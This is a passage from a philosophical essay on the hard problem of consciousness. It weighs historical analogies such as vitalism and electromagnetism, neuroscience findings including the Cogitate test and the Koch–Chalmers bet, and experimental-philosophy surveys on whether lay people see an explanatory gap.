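The history supports Chalmers on most points. LaPorte shows that "vitalism" named several different claims, and that scientists refuted the ones that experiments could test. One was that only living tissue can make organic chemicals. In 1828 the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, from ammonia and cyanate. The chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius answered that urea must not be fully organic, and others worried that Wöhler's cyanate had come from an animal's horn. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from wholly inorganic materials. Vitalists then retreated to narrower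 claims, such as that fermentation needs living organisms, and these turned out to be wrong too.

Another claim was that no mechanism could control how an embryo develops. Wilhelm Roux had killed one of the two cells of a divided frog's egg, and the other grew into half an embryo, as one might expect if each cell carried the instructions for only its own part of the body. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin's egg, and each grew into a complete, smaller animal. Driesch thought that no machine could do this, so he proposed that a non-physical agent, which he called entelechy, guides development.

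LaPorte points out that all these disputes were about which mechanisms exist in living things, and nobody doubted that learning more about mechanisms could settle them. Some people do doubt that it could settle questions about pain. LaPorte imagines a war victim with brain damage whose C-fibres fire normally but give him the taste of beer. Doctors would have to revise their list of which brain states go with which feelings, but not their physics or chemistry. By contrast, if a stomach met all the right conditions and did not digest food, their chemistry would have to be wrong.

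Some vitalists did ask about feelings. L. R. Wheeler, in a 1939 history of vitalism, was still arguing that matter alone could not account for sensation. Biologists never answered this argument and left it to philosophers, who call it the mind–body problem. LaPorte concludes that the record gives no ground for optimism about explaining experience, because scientists solved only the vitalist problems that were unlike it. Dennett does not really disagree about the historical vitalists, since he writes that nobody would have taken them seriously if they had not been trying to explain reproduction, metabolism and other observable things.

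Garrett's *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness* (2006) defends the comparison against Chalmers. The best historical case for it is Nehemiah Grew, an English botanist whom Garrett had studied in an earlier paper. In 1701 Grew wrote that the parts of a watch are no more alive when properly assembled than when they lie in a heap. He added that joining nerves to an ear, and a brain to the nerves, only adds one body to another and can never produce life. A well-made watch keeps time, so Grew accepted that organised matter can do things, but he thought life was something further that no arrangement of parts could supply.

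This counts against Chalmers's claim that there was never a hard problem of life, even for vitalists. But it supports the argument from the record less than it seems to. Grew did not claim that a watch that grew, healed and bred might still not be alive. He also asked how an ear could hear, which may already be a question about experience. If so, the part of his puzzle that most resembles the hard problem is the hard problem itself, which biologists have not solved.

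A better precedent comes from Broad, whose archangel could not predict the smell of ammonia. In the same 1925 book, Broad argued that nobody could deduce the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine, however much they knew about the two elements. Within a few years, physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds. Scientists thus closed a gap that an able philosopher had declared permanent. But quantum mechanics did not enable the archangel to predict the smell, so Broad's gap about experience is still open.

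Reductionists can reply that Chalmers benefits from hindsight. It seems obvious to us that being alive consists in performing functions, but perhaps only because biologists have explained those functions. LaPorte himself notes that people now use "vitalism" only for the claims that scientists refuted or dropped, which makes the vitalists look more confused than they were. If neuroscientists succeed, our descendants may find it just as obvious that experience was always a matter of functions. Dennett adds that Chalmers has to give a reason for thinking that the vitalist's question rests on a conceptual mistake and his own does not.

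Chalmers gives a reason why the hard problem would have no good precedent. When we observe things outside us, he says, we observe only what they are made of, how they are arranged and what they do, so no one could have evidence that life or heat includes anything more. Experience is the only thing we know in another way, by having it. But type-A physicalists deny that having an experience tells us about anything beyond functions, so they will reject this reason along with the rest of Chalmers's position. The third premise therefore cannot settle their dispute with Chalmers, because people will judge it according to the side they already take.

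### What Galileo set aside

Philip Goff and Thomas Nagel think that physics succeeded partly because physicists ignored how things look and feel. Galileo proposed doing so in *The Assayer* (1623), in a discussion of heat. He wrote that he could not think of a body without its shape, size, place and motion, but could easily think of it without a colour, taste or smell. He concluded that colours, tastes and smells exist only in the perceiver. He compared heat to a tickle. A hand does the same thing when it moves over a statue as when it moves over a living man, but the man may feel a tickle, and nobody would say the tickle is in the hand. Likewise, Galileo thought, fire consists of tiny moving particles, and the warmth is in us.

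Physicists could then describe fire entirely in terms of quantities. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Nagel argued that this decision created the mind–body problem, because scientists had reached a mathematical description of the world by subtracting appearances and the minds that have them. Goff made a similar argument in *Galileo's Error* (2019). If they are right, the success of physics in explaining everything else is weak evidence that it will explain experience. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who fishes with a net whose holes are two inches wide and announces that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Even a huge catch would not support this conclusion, because smaller creatures pass through the net.

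In Scientific American's *Understanding Consciousness Goes Beyond Exploring Brain Chemistry*, Goff adds that scientists usually posit things they cannot see, such as particles, to explain things they can see, but an experience is something they want to explain that nobody else can observe. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, goes further and argues that a science of experience is a category error, because scientific findings must be open to any observer, even an alien who has never heard of Earth, whereas an experience is defined by how things are for the person having it. Love suggests replacing "consciousness" with "the meaning of life" in the title of a scientific theory and seeing whether it still makes sense. We can use surveys to find out when people find life meaningful, but not to find out what the meaning of life is.

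Love concludes too quickly that science cannot capture experience. Type-B physicalists would say that a textbook can cover every fact about toothache without giving anyone a toothache. The conclusion follows from Love's account of science only if experience is something beyond what any observer could in principle find out, which physicalists dispute.

The history also allows a more hopeful reading than Goff's. Scientists often set a question aside and return to it later. Isaac Newton declined to say what causes gravity, and Albert Einstein explained it more than two centuries later. Charles Darwin published his theory of evolution without knowing how heredity works.

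Scientists have since had real success with some of the sensory qualities that Galileo left out. In the nineteenth century Thomas Young and Hermann von Helmholtz traced colour vision to three kinds of receptor in the eye. Later physiologists found cells that signal red by increasing their activity and green by decreasing it, which helps to explain why nothing looks reddish green. These discoveries explain how colours relate to one another, which Chalmers counts as structure. But nobody has yet used them to explain why red looks the way it does, or why it looks like anything at all.

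### New fundamentals in physics

Physicists have also solved some problems by accepting new things as basic. In the early 1860s Maxwell tried to picture magnetism mechanically, as a medium of spinning cells with small particles rolling between them like idle wheels in a machine. Physicists looked for a mechanical account for decades before they gave up and accepted electric charge and the electromagnetic field as basic. Chalmers follows this precedent in proposing that experience is basic too.

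This history is awkward for Churchland, because the explanation of light is one of its main results. Physicists showed that light is just electromagnetic waves, but only after they accepted the electromagnetic field, which was not part of physics in 1800. Someone who said in 1800 that existing physics could never explain light would have been right.

Scientists have also added many basic things that they later had to remove, which weakens Chalmers's case. In 1789 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier listed light and caloric, a weightless fluid that was supposed to be heat, among the simple substances. Physicists abandoned caloric in the nineteenth century, when they came to understand heat as motion. Liebig and the French anatomist Xavier Bichat regarded vital forces as natural forces comparable to gravity, and biologists never found them.

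Physicists kept charge in their theories because it had effects they could measure. A charged rod attracts scraps of paper, and someone who leaves charge out of the calculation will predict the wrong motion. Dualists who accept that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause cannot say that leaving out experience would make physical predictions wrong. Dennett thinks this makes their proposal worse than vitalism, which "at least … had a project."

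Chalmers answers that physicists did not introduce space and time to explain something else either, and that all our evidence for them is spatial and temporal. So a basic feature need not start out as a hypothesis. But physicists need space and time to predict a planet's path, whereas they could predict a person's behaviour without referring to experience if physical causes are sufficient to produce it. The comparison with charge therefore shows that adding experience to the list of basic features would be scientifically respectable, but it gives little reason to do so.

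### Why a missing precedent does not show a gap

Even if Chalmers, Goff and Nagel are right that the successes of science are no evidence about experience, it does not follow that science will fail to explain it. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after an unbroken run of them. After 20 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate is 21/22, or about 95%. Suppose someone who ignored this record would give science a 30% chance of explaining experience. If the record is irrelevant, the 30% estimate is the one to use, and it is lower than 95% but not zero. Both numbers are illustrative, and 20 out of 20 is generous, since people who list the successes of science tend to leave out the problems that scientists have not solved.

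If the person is 90% sure that experience belongs with life, heat and light, the overall chance of success is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 89%. If they are 50% sure, it is about 63%, and if they are 10% sure, about 37%. If the reply convinces them completely, the chance falls to 30%, their estimate before they looked at the record. To lower it further, they would need an argument that experience resists physical explanation, such as the Mary or zombie argument.

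Each part of the reply also fits the view that experience is physical. The case of life may differ from that of experience because we think about our own experiences with special concepts, as type-B physicalists say. Galileo's decision to leave out sensations may explain why physics has no terms for them, but it doesn't show that they are not physical. Physicists sometimes had to add something new, but often they did not.

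The failure of vitalism is evidence against interactionism, which requires some physical events in the brain to lack sufficient physical causes. Driesch, Liebig and Bichat made comparable claims about other parts of the body, but biologists looked for the extra influence and did not find it. This makes it less likely that neuroscientists will find one in the brain, though it does not close the explanatory gap.

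### The search for neural correlates

In 1990 Crick and Koch urged neuroscientists to look for the neural correlates of consciousness. The neural correlate of an experience is the smallest set of brain events that is enough for someone to have it. Researchers can look for it by keeping what the eyes receive fixed while the experience changes. If an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other, most people see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. Brain activity that changes along with what people see is a candidate for the correlate.

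People in these experiments usually have to say what they see, so the brain activity that accompanies awareness may come from preparing the answer. Researchers had long noticed a large electrical wave, the P3b, about a third of a second after someone becomes aware of a stimulus. In 2014 Michael Pitts and colleagues found that the wave disappeared when people saw a shape but did not have to do anything about it. The P3b therefore seems to reflect the task rather than awareness of the shape.

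In 1998, during a conference in Bremen, Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that scientists would find clear neural correlates of consciousness within 25 years (Hurt, 2023, *How Close Is Science to Solving the Problem of Consciousness?*). In June 2023 Koch conceded that they had not, and gave Chalmers six bottles of 1978 Madeira. He then proposed another 25-year bet, at double or nothing. Chalmers accepted, but said that he would be happy to lose and thought he was more likely to this time because the technology had improved.

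The bet's terms were narrower than Goff suggests when he describes it as a bet that the science of consciousness would be finished by now. As Hurt points out, Koch could have won without anyone solving the hard problem, and he could still win the rematch that way. His loss shows that the easy problems are difficult, as Chalmers had said they would be. It is hardly evidence that the gap is real, because he lost over a question that both men think experiments can answer.

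### The test of two theories

The results that decided the bet came from tests of two leading theories against each other. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, we become conscious of something when the brain makes information about it widely available for use in memory, speech and planning. According to integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed and Koch supports, a system is conscious to the degree that it carries more information as a unified whole than its parts do separately.

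Supporters of both theories helped a neutral group, the Cogitate Consortium, design the test. They wrote down in advance what each theory predicted and which results would count against it. The consortium published the findings in *Nature* in April 2025. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw particular targets. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the magnetic fields of another 102 people's brains. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

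| Question | Global workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about what someone sees? | Areas at the front of the brain as well as visual areas | Areas at the back, with the front adding nothing | Areas at the back did; the front carried the kind of thing, such as a face, but not which face |
| How long does the activity last? | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | As long as the image stays on the screen | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image; there was generally no burst when it disappeared |
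| Which areas act in step with one another? | Front and back, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Front and early visual areas, briefly; there was no lasting link at the back |

Each theory did badly on an important prediction. If the brain broadcasts every change in what we see, it should have broadcast the disappearance of the image. A supporter of global workspace theory can reply that participants had no reason to notice exactly when an image vanished, but that explanation came after the result. The missing link at the back of the brain is at least as serious for integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness is unity among the parts. But the evidence for that failure is weaker, because the electrodes covered only a few of the relevant places.

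The test was also limited because participants saw all the images clearly, so the researchers could compare seeing one thing with seeing another, but not seeing with failing to see. In September 2023, after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the experiment had not tested the core of the theory. The theory's best-known consequence, that a suitable power grid could be more conscious than a person, is very hard to test. Love asks how anyone would find out, since a power grid cannot report what it feels.

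Other recent work has been more successful, partly because it asks narrower questions. In 2025 a Chinese team reported in *Science* on five patients who had electrodes deep in their brains to treat severe headaches. When the patients noticed a faint image, activity in certain parts of the thalamus, a relay station near the centre of the brain, began earlier and was stronger than activity in the prefrontal cortex. The sample was small, but few studies had recorded directly from the human thalamus during this kind of task.

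In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported on 241 people with severe brain injuries who did not visibly respond to commands. The researchers asked them to imagine actions such as opening and closing a hand, and scans or electrical recordings showed that 60 of them, a quarter, were following the instructions. Hardly anyone doubts that these patients are conscious, and finding them matters a great deal to their families and doctors. But the researchers found them by detecting an ability, as most measurements in the field do. Love notes that no physical measurement can yet prove or disprove a person's report of pain, and researchers still judge any new test against such reports.

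### Why correlates fit every view

Suppose Koch wins his second bet because neuroscientists discover a pattern of brain activity, N, that is present whenever someone is in pain and absent otherwise, and they can start or stop a pain by starting or stopping N. Chalmers would say they had found one side of a basic law connecting brains with experience. Papineau would say N is pain. McGinn would say N produces pain because of a property we cannot conceive of, and Frankish would say N is what introspection misrepresents as a simple, private feeling. All four expected something like N to exist, so finding it would not favour any of their views.

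A correlation between brain activity and experience rules out some theories. If pain turned out to depend on the thalamus, a theory that located it entirely in the cortex would be false. Such correlations may also help us work out which animals can feel pain, at least if their brains are similar enough to ours. But people who disagree about the hard problem can accept the same theory of where and when experience occurs.

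Goff suggests looking for a process in the brain that nobody could predict, even in principle, from the chemistry and physics of its parts. If neuroscientists found one that occurred only when people were conscious, it would count strongly against every kind of physicalism, and against epiphenomenalism, the dualist view that experience has no physical effects. Goff points out that we know little about how individual cells carry out the large-scale work of the brain, so nobody has ruled this out. But biologists once proposed vital forces to explain life and later abandoned them, which makes such a discovery unlikely. If neuroscientists traced every movement of a body to ordinary physical causes, that would refute interactionism, but not epiphenomenalism, Russellian monism or physicalism.

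Scientists could also try to predict an experience that nobody has had. Something close to this happened in 2025, when a team at the University of California, Berkeley, used lasers to stimulate almost only one of the three types of colour receptor in a small patch of the retina. Ordinary light cannot do this, because it always excites neighbouring types too. The five participants saw a blue-green, which the team called "olo", that was so intense they had to add white light before it matched any natural colour.

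The researchers could predict from physiology that olo would lie outside the normal range of colours, and roughly in which direction. But neither they nor readers of their paper could learn from physiology what olo looks like. Jackson's thought experiment about Fred, who sees an extra colour, has therefore partly come true, with the result Jackson predicted in 1982. Physicalists who think that Mary needs a new concept or ability predicted it too. A different result would have been much more informative. Suppose someone who had never seen colours studied the brain, then correctly named coloured cards at first sight, without instruments and without inferring the colours from brightness. Chalmers and McGinn would both find that very hard to explain, and Dennett would have the demonstration that his claim about Mary has always lacked.

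Illusionists might hope for a discovery about why consciousness seems mysterious. Suppose researchers found the mechanism that makes people think pain is more than a brain process, and could switch it off for an hour. Volunteers would still wince, complain and say that the pain was awful, but they would no longer see why anyone thinks there is a hard problem. Chalmers would have to say that switching off the mechanism had made them unable to see a real question. That is possible, but it would look like special pleading unless he could say what they had lost. The discovery would support Papineau as much as Frankish, though, because the mechanism could also be the source of our intuitive dualism.

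## Whether people without philosophical training see a gap

If philosophers created the hard problem by misusing words, people who have never studied philosophy should find nothing puzzling about the link between brain activity and pain. If the gap is obvious to anyone who attends to their own pain, most people should see it, at least when asked a suitable question. Frankish should expect the same result as Chalmers, because an illusion that comes from introspection ought to affect everyone who introspects.

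### Robots that see red

Philosophers group seeing red with feeling pain because there is something it is like to do either. Ned Block called this the common-sense conception of experience, and Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, tested whether people without philosophical training share it. They reasoned, there and in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, that if the shared feature is obvious from a person's own experience, such people should treat the two states alike.

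Each participant read one story about either Timmy, an ordinary student, or Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera for eyes. In some stories the character picks out a red box when told to, and in others he grasps a box, gets an electric shock and lets go. Timmy and Jimmy behave in exactly the same way. Participants rated whether the character saw red, or felt pain, from 1 (clearly no) to 7 (clearly yes). The website survey produced 603 usable answers, 372 of them from "philosophers", a group that included students still taking a degree in the subject.

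| Average answer | Robot saw red | Robot felt pain | Student saw red | Student felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 3.48 | 2.02 | 5.90 | 6.44 |
| Everyone else | 5.15 | 2.54 | 5.98 | 6.15 |

Non-philosophers thought that the robot saw red but felt no pain, while philosophers tended to deny both. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. They proposed that people sort mental states by valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant they are. Pain is unpleasant, and seeing red is usually neither.

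The groups do differ, but less than this summary suggests. Philosophers also gave the robot a rating about a point and a half higher for seeing red than for feeling pain, and their average for red was close to "not sure". The crucial figure for non-philosophers, 5.15, comes from 52 people.

A follow-up study asked 177 students what the robot could smell. The average answer was about 4.1 for bananas and for vomit, but 5.3 for isoamyl acetate, a chemical that smells of bananas. Sytsma and Machery thought people were more willing to say the robot smelled the chemical because its name called up nothing pleasant or unpleasant. But a chemical's name also suggests detection, as when an alarm detects smoke. Critics make the same complaint about "seeing red", which can mean only telling red things from others. Someone who took it that way could agree that the robot saw red while denying that it had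 any experience.

Asking whether the robot, Jimmy, "experienced" red might not help, because in ordinary English an experience is usually something significant, such as meeting a bear in the woods. Another problem with the inference is that someone who thinks Jimmy has visual experiences but no pains would give the lay pattern of answers while having exactly the concept philosophers have.

Later work has mostly accepted the pattern but disputed the explanation. In two further experiments, people's willingness to attribute smells and emotions to a simple robot did not depend on valence. Sytsma himself came to think that people regard colours and pains as qualities out in the world, with pain in the toe much as red is in the tomato. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, found limits to what robot studies can reveal, and concluded that ordinary people do have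 a notion of felt qualities but think of them as physical. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extended the original study across cultures and again found people readier to attribute colour experiences than pains to robots. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of sampling, though the translated question may be as ambiguous as the original.

### Love, headaches and the limits of science

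Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018), in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, asked 317 online participants about mental phenomena rather than robots. The 46 items included falling in love, having headaches and reaching for objects. Participants rated statements of the form "Science could one day fully explain ___" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They then rated every item on one further feature, such as how complex it was or whether it was unique to humans.

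People most doubted that science could explain phenomena they thought involved a feeling only the person having it could know. Across the 46 items, this feature correlated with confidence in science at −0.67. Complexity made no difference, so people were not simply guessing which problems would take longest to solve. They were also more doubtful about things they thought people do deliberately and abilities that seemed to set humans apart from other animals.

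This resembles the hard problem, but a second study with 218 people suggests that the doubt may have more to do with privacy. The best predictor of doubt was whether outsiders can only guess at the state. After the researchers controlled for this and for introspection, whether there is something it is like to be in the state made no detectable difference. The three features overlapped so much that their separate effects are uncertain. Still, privacy is different from the hard problem, because a perfect pain detector would end the privacy of pain without explaining why pain hurts.

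Sytsma and Ozdemir raised a simpler objection, which Díaz partly endorses in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (2021). For nearly all the items that involve experience, the average answer was above the neutral point, so people were less optimistic about these phenomena but still optimistic. In the largest versions of the study, with 92 items, the overall average was 4.76 among online participants and 4.83 among 299 Berkeley undergraduates. Few people seem to hold a view as strong as Chalmers's claim that a physical explanation will never be enough.

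### Whether pain is just brain activity

Díaz tested philosophers' comparison between pain and water on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks. In the first study, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in a particular brain region, the dorsal posterior insula, and that the location of this activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a matching story about water and H2O. They then rated two statements about each story on a scale from 1 to 6. For pain, the statements were that brain activity fully explains its properties and that "the feeling of pain is just neural activity" in that region.

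| Participants | What they read first | Agreed that brain activity fully explains pain | Agreed that pain is just brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | The findings about pain and the brain | 81% | 79% |
| 64 | The same text, a shorter one or nothing | 81% | 77% |
| 60 | A text calling pain subjective and its relation to the brain controversial | 47% | 57% |

People in the first study agreed about as much with the statements about pain as with those about water. People in the second agreed somewhat more with those about water, but how much they had read made no significant difference. So these people did not start out with a sense of mystery that the scientific explanation then removed.

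The third text pushed readers the other way, and agreement fell sharply. Díaz asked people to explain their answers and, with two other coders, sorted the explanations of those who denied that pain is just brain activity. Fifteen people, a quarter of the sample, wrote something like "pain is more than just neural activity". Fifteen explanations, some from the same people, included the complaint that the science was immature. The coders often disagreed about how to classify the explanations, and Díaz warns against relying on this result.

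A fourth study, with 119 people, added statements that there is a gap. On a combined measure, 41% leaned towards a gap, 48% leaned against one and 11% were neutral. Those who rated the neuroscience as good or complete were less likely to see a gap. Díaz concluded that people who see a gap do so mostly because they distrust the science, and that this suggests consciousness poses no hard problem.

The conclusion goes beyond the data. Someone who already thinks that pain is more than brain activity will probably rate a study that equates them as poor science, in which case the distrust results from the intuition. Díaz tested for this by checking whether attention to one's inner life explained the link between the two, and found that it did not. But the questionnaire measured that attention with items such as whether being in touch with one's emotions is essential, and a person could agree with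 that without ever having wondered about how pain feels.

The averages in the fourth study also cast doubt on the first two. On a scale where 4 is neutral, the average rating was 4.24 for the statement that brain activity fully explains pain's properties, and 4.33 for the statement that it cannot explain what it is like to feel pain. Some people probably accepted both, perhaps because they took "properties" to mean location and strength, or because people tend to agree with survey statements. The first two studies offered only physicalist statements, so the 80% figure is probably too high. Around half seems a better estimate of how many people would accept that brain activity explains pain after considering both sides.

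### Zombies and duplicates

Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma argue in *Zombie Intuitions* (2021) that the hard problem ultimately rests on our finding zombies conceivable. They suspected that the word "zombie" is partly responsible for this, because it usually refers to the mindless creatures of horror films, and readers may keep assuming mindlessness even when a philosopher tells them to imagine something else. According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma's “Zombie Intuitions”*, they ran three studies of how people use the word, four surveys, and an experiment. People gave different answers when a story said "zombies" than when it said "duplicates", and with the neutral word only a small minority found such creatures conceivable. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, about 61% of professional philosophers called zombies conceivable.

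Fischer and Sytsma found in a preliminary study that lay people could not competently answer direct questions about conceivability. They therefore used a test that Chalmers had outlined, in which people imagine a scenario and then judge what is true in it. If someone reads that a duplicate has no experience and then says that it feels pain, they may have noticed an incoherence, as Dennett would hope, or lost track of the story. Chalmers's argument also concerns what remains conceivable after ideal reasoning, and survey participants don't reason ideally. Someone could also share Levine's puzzlement about explanation without finding zombies conceivable.

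### Chalmers's reply

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers cautiously assumed that the intuitions behind the hard problem are widespread, and said that ordinary people readily express puzzlement about consciousness. According to Closer to Truth, about a quarter of the replies from 39 colleagues discussed whether these intuitions are widespread. Chalmers responded to them in *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* (2020).

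Chalmers defines the intuitions as "dispositions to make certain key judgments", so a person can have the intuition that pain is more than brain activity without ever having thought about it. He can therefore accept that few people spontaneously feel puzzled and still hold that most would if asked to consider the question. He claimed that most people have the tendency, or at least most of those in today's Western societies who are inclined to reflect. He also extended the complaint about "seeing red" to "experiencing red", which he thinks is less likely than "feeling pain" to make people think of phenomenal consciousness.

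The distinction reconciles Chalmers's view with some of the evidence. He might expect the result of Díaz's third study, in which a few sentences about subjectivity brought out doubts in about half the sample. But people can be disposed to doubt many things. A good lecture on Zeno's paradoxes can make people briefly doubt that a runner could ever overtake a tortoise, without showing that they doubted it before. According to *Regular people*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, Frankish and the philosopher Peter Carruthers say they have to work to convince students that there is a hard problem. Those students may have had a hidden disposition or may simply have been open to persuasion.

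The claim that people see a gap when prompted is worth making only if it limits how much prompting is allowed. A fair test might require that a short, neutral question leads most people to see a gap, and that an equally short prompt for the other side does not easily change their minds. On the present evidence the claim fails this test, because the people in Díaz's studies agreed with whichever view the text favoured, and leaned towards physicalism when they had read nothing.

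Limiting the claim to reflective people, as Chalmers does, has not given it better support so far. Díaz gave participants four trick questions, such as what position a runner is in after passing the person in second place. People who avoided the tempting wrong answers were no more likely to see a gap. This is only weak evidence against Chalmers, because people can avoid a hasty answer without having thought for long about experience. Rorot (2021) makes the more basic objection that "intuition" is itself an unclear notion, and that what people take intuitions to be largely determines what they will say about consciousness.

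### Where the intuition might come from

Even a minority intuition needs an explanation, and the proposed ones differ about who should have it and what should prompt it.

| Proposed source | Who should see a gap | What should seem most mysterious |
|---|---|---|
| Innate dualism about minds and bodies | Nearly everyone, from childhood | Thought, love and will as much as pain |
| Religious teaching | People brought up to believe in a soul or free will | Will, and whatever sets humans apart |
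| Introspection that hides the brain's machinery | Nearly everyone, when prompted | Any experience, colours included |
| Certainty about sensory qualities | Thinkers who know that appearances can mislead | Vivid sensations such as red |
| A wish to be understood | People who have language and want to share what they feel | Whatever is hardest to put into words |
| Doubts about the science | People who think the neuroscience is weak | Whatever scientists have explained least |

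Paul Bloom has argued that people are natural-born dualists. Gottlieb and Lombrozo's results fit this quite well, since their participants doubted that science could explain love, compassion and deliberate action. But this is dualism about the whole mind, like Descartes's, and does not single out the feel of pain. Díaz's participants mostly thought that pain was brain activity. Papineau, who traces the gap to intuitive dualism, could answer that they may have agreed with this statement without really believing it, as he says of his fellow physicalists.

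*Is Some Science Off Limits?* (Sinai and Synapses) suggests that religion may reinforce the doubts about will and human uniqueness. Surveys could check this by comparing believers with people who grew up without religion. *Do regular people see a hard problem of consciousness?* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2023) suggests that the narrower puzzle about feelings becomes intuitive to people while they are giving up a broader dualism. If so, this intuition should be most common among people who have recently stopped believing in a soul.

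The introspective explanation is mostly Chalmers's own, and he now combines seven elements in it. Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson offer a related explanation. They think the brain constantly guesses at the causes of what reaches the senses, and treats some guesses, such as "red", as nearly certain, because hesitating over a predator's red beak would be dangerous. A thinker who learns that appearances can mislead will hold on to "red" while doubting its cause, and may conclude that redness is a special inner quality. This predicts that colours will puzzle people at least as much as pains do. Díaz expects the opposite because of the robot studies, but nobody has yet asked people a version of his questions about colour.

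Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, think this leaves out other people. They hold that humans have a special urge to make their inner states known, and that words cannot do it. They estimate that the optic nerve carries about ten million bits a second, while a person can consciously report perhaps a few hundred. On their account, something is always lost, and people who badly want to be understood experience the loss as a gap that no explanation can fill. As evidence they cite Joseph, a deaf eleven-year-old with no language whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks met. Joseph could draw and learn noughts and crosses but could not grasp what a question was, and Sacks thought he yearned to communicate.

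The explanation is appealing but seems to cover too much. No description of a thunderstorm captures every drop, yet nobody concludes that storms are beyond physics. Fernando and colleagues could reply that nobody longs to have a thunderstorm understood. But if the longing makes the difference, people with the strongest wish to share their feelings should be the most troubled by the hard problem, which a questionnaire could test. The account also has trouble with simple feelings, since the throb in a toe contains far less detail than the view from a window, and philosophers find it just as puzzling. Joseph's case cannot separate the effect of wishing to be understood from the effect of having language, since anyone without language would be unable to state the problem.

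Fernando and colleagues also trace the ease of imagining zombies to infancy, when a caregiver's blank face causes distress. If Fischer and Sytsma are right, most people do not find zombies easy to imagine, so there may be less to explain. Fernando and colleagues say their account neither proves nor disproves that there is a gap.

### What lay opinion can show

Whether most people see a problem is a poor guide to whether it is real. Few people ever wonder why the sky is dark at night, but the darkness needs explaining, because if the universe were infinite, unchanging and evenly filled with stars, every line of sight would end at a star and the whole sky would be bright. Much of the answer is that the universe has a finite age. Widely held beliefs can also be wrong. People who have not studied physics commonly expect a heavy stone to fall much faster than a light one. The NPR article on Gottlieb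 and Lombrozo's work, excerpted in Mad in America's *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (2017), makes the same point about their findings, which concern what people believe about science, not what science can explain.

Chalmers put the burden of proof on Dennett partly by appealing to what most people think. If about half of people or fewer see anything to explain beyond the functions, that argument is much weaker, though the arguments about structure and function are unaffected. Chalmers also needs to explain why people overlook a problem about their own experience, which he thinks they know best. Nobody is acquainted with the geometry of the night sky in that way. His best answer is probably that knowing pain is not enough, because to see the gap a person must also imagine a finished physical explanation and notice what it leaves out, which few people have any reason to do.

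The surveys are at least as much of a problem for Frankish. If ordinary people are under no illusion about phenomenal properties, he has no general illusion to explain, and Mandik's suspicion that the trouble comes from philosophers' technical vocabulary becomes more plausible. So does Hacker's charge of verbal confusion, but Hacker still has to explain why a quarter of Díaz's third sample said, in plain words and after one paragraph of prompting, that pain is more than brain activity.

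### Training or selection

In *Is the 'Hard Problem of Consciousness' Nonsense Invented by Philosophers?*, an episode of the podcast Mind Chat, Machery holds that academic philosophers invented the concept of phenomenal consciousness. The philosopher Michelle Liu argued against him. They disagree partly about why 62% of professional philosophers accept a hard problem when lay people seem much less inclined to. Philosophers' training may have taught them to see it, or people who already saw it may have been more likely to become philosophers. We can't tell from existing data which explanation is right. Gottlieb and Lombrozo found no relation between students' confidence in science and the number of psychology courses they had taken, but they asked each student only once, so they could not track whether anyone's confidence changed. Byrd reports in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* that scores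 on tests of reflective thinking correlate with certain philosophical views even among philosophers, but that reflection is only part of the explanation.

To find out, researchers would need to follow students who apply to a philosophy of mind course with more applicants than places, at a university willing to fill it by lottery. They would question all the applicants before the first lecture, about colours as well as pains, using a neutral text and statements on both sides of the issue. They would question them again when the course ended and a year later, and record who went on to study more philosophy.

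If training creates the intuition, the two groups should start out alike, but the students who won a place should see a gap more often by the end. If selection explains it, the course should change little, but the students who carry on with philosophy should already have been unusually likely to see a gap before their first lecture. Both could be true, and researchers could measure both effects with this design. Suppose that a quarter of students see a gap at the start and that the course raises this to 40%. With about 150 students in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. A few large universities working together could recruit that many.

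The lecturers' opinions would have to vary as well. If students of a follower of Dennett and students of a follower of Chalmers moved in opposite directions, they would be picking up their teachers' views. If students came to see a gap even when their lecturer argued all term that there was none, Chalmers would have much better evidence for a disposition to see one than any survey has yet provided.
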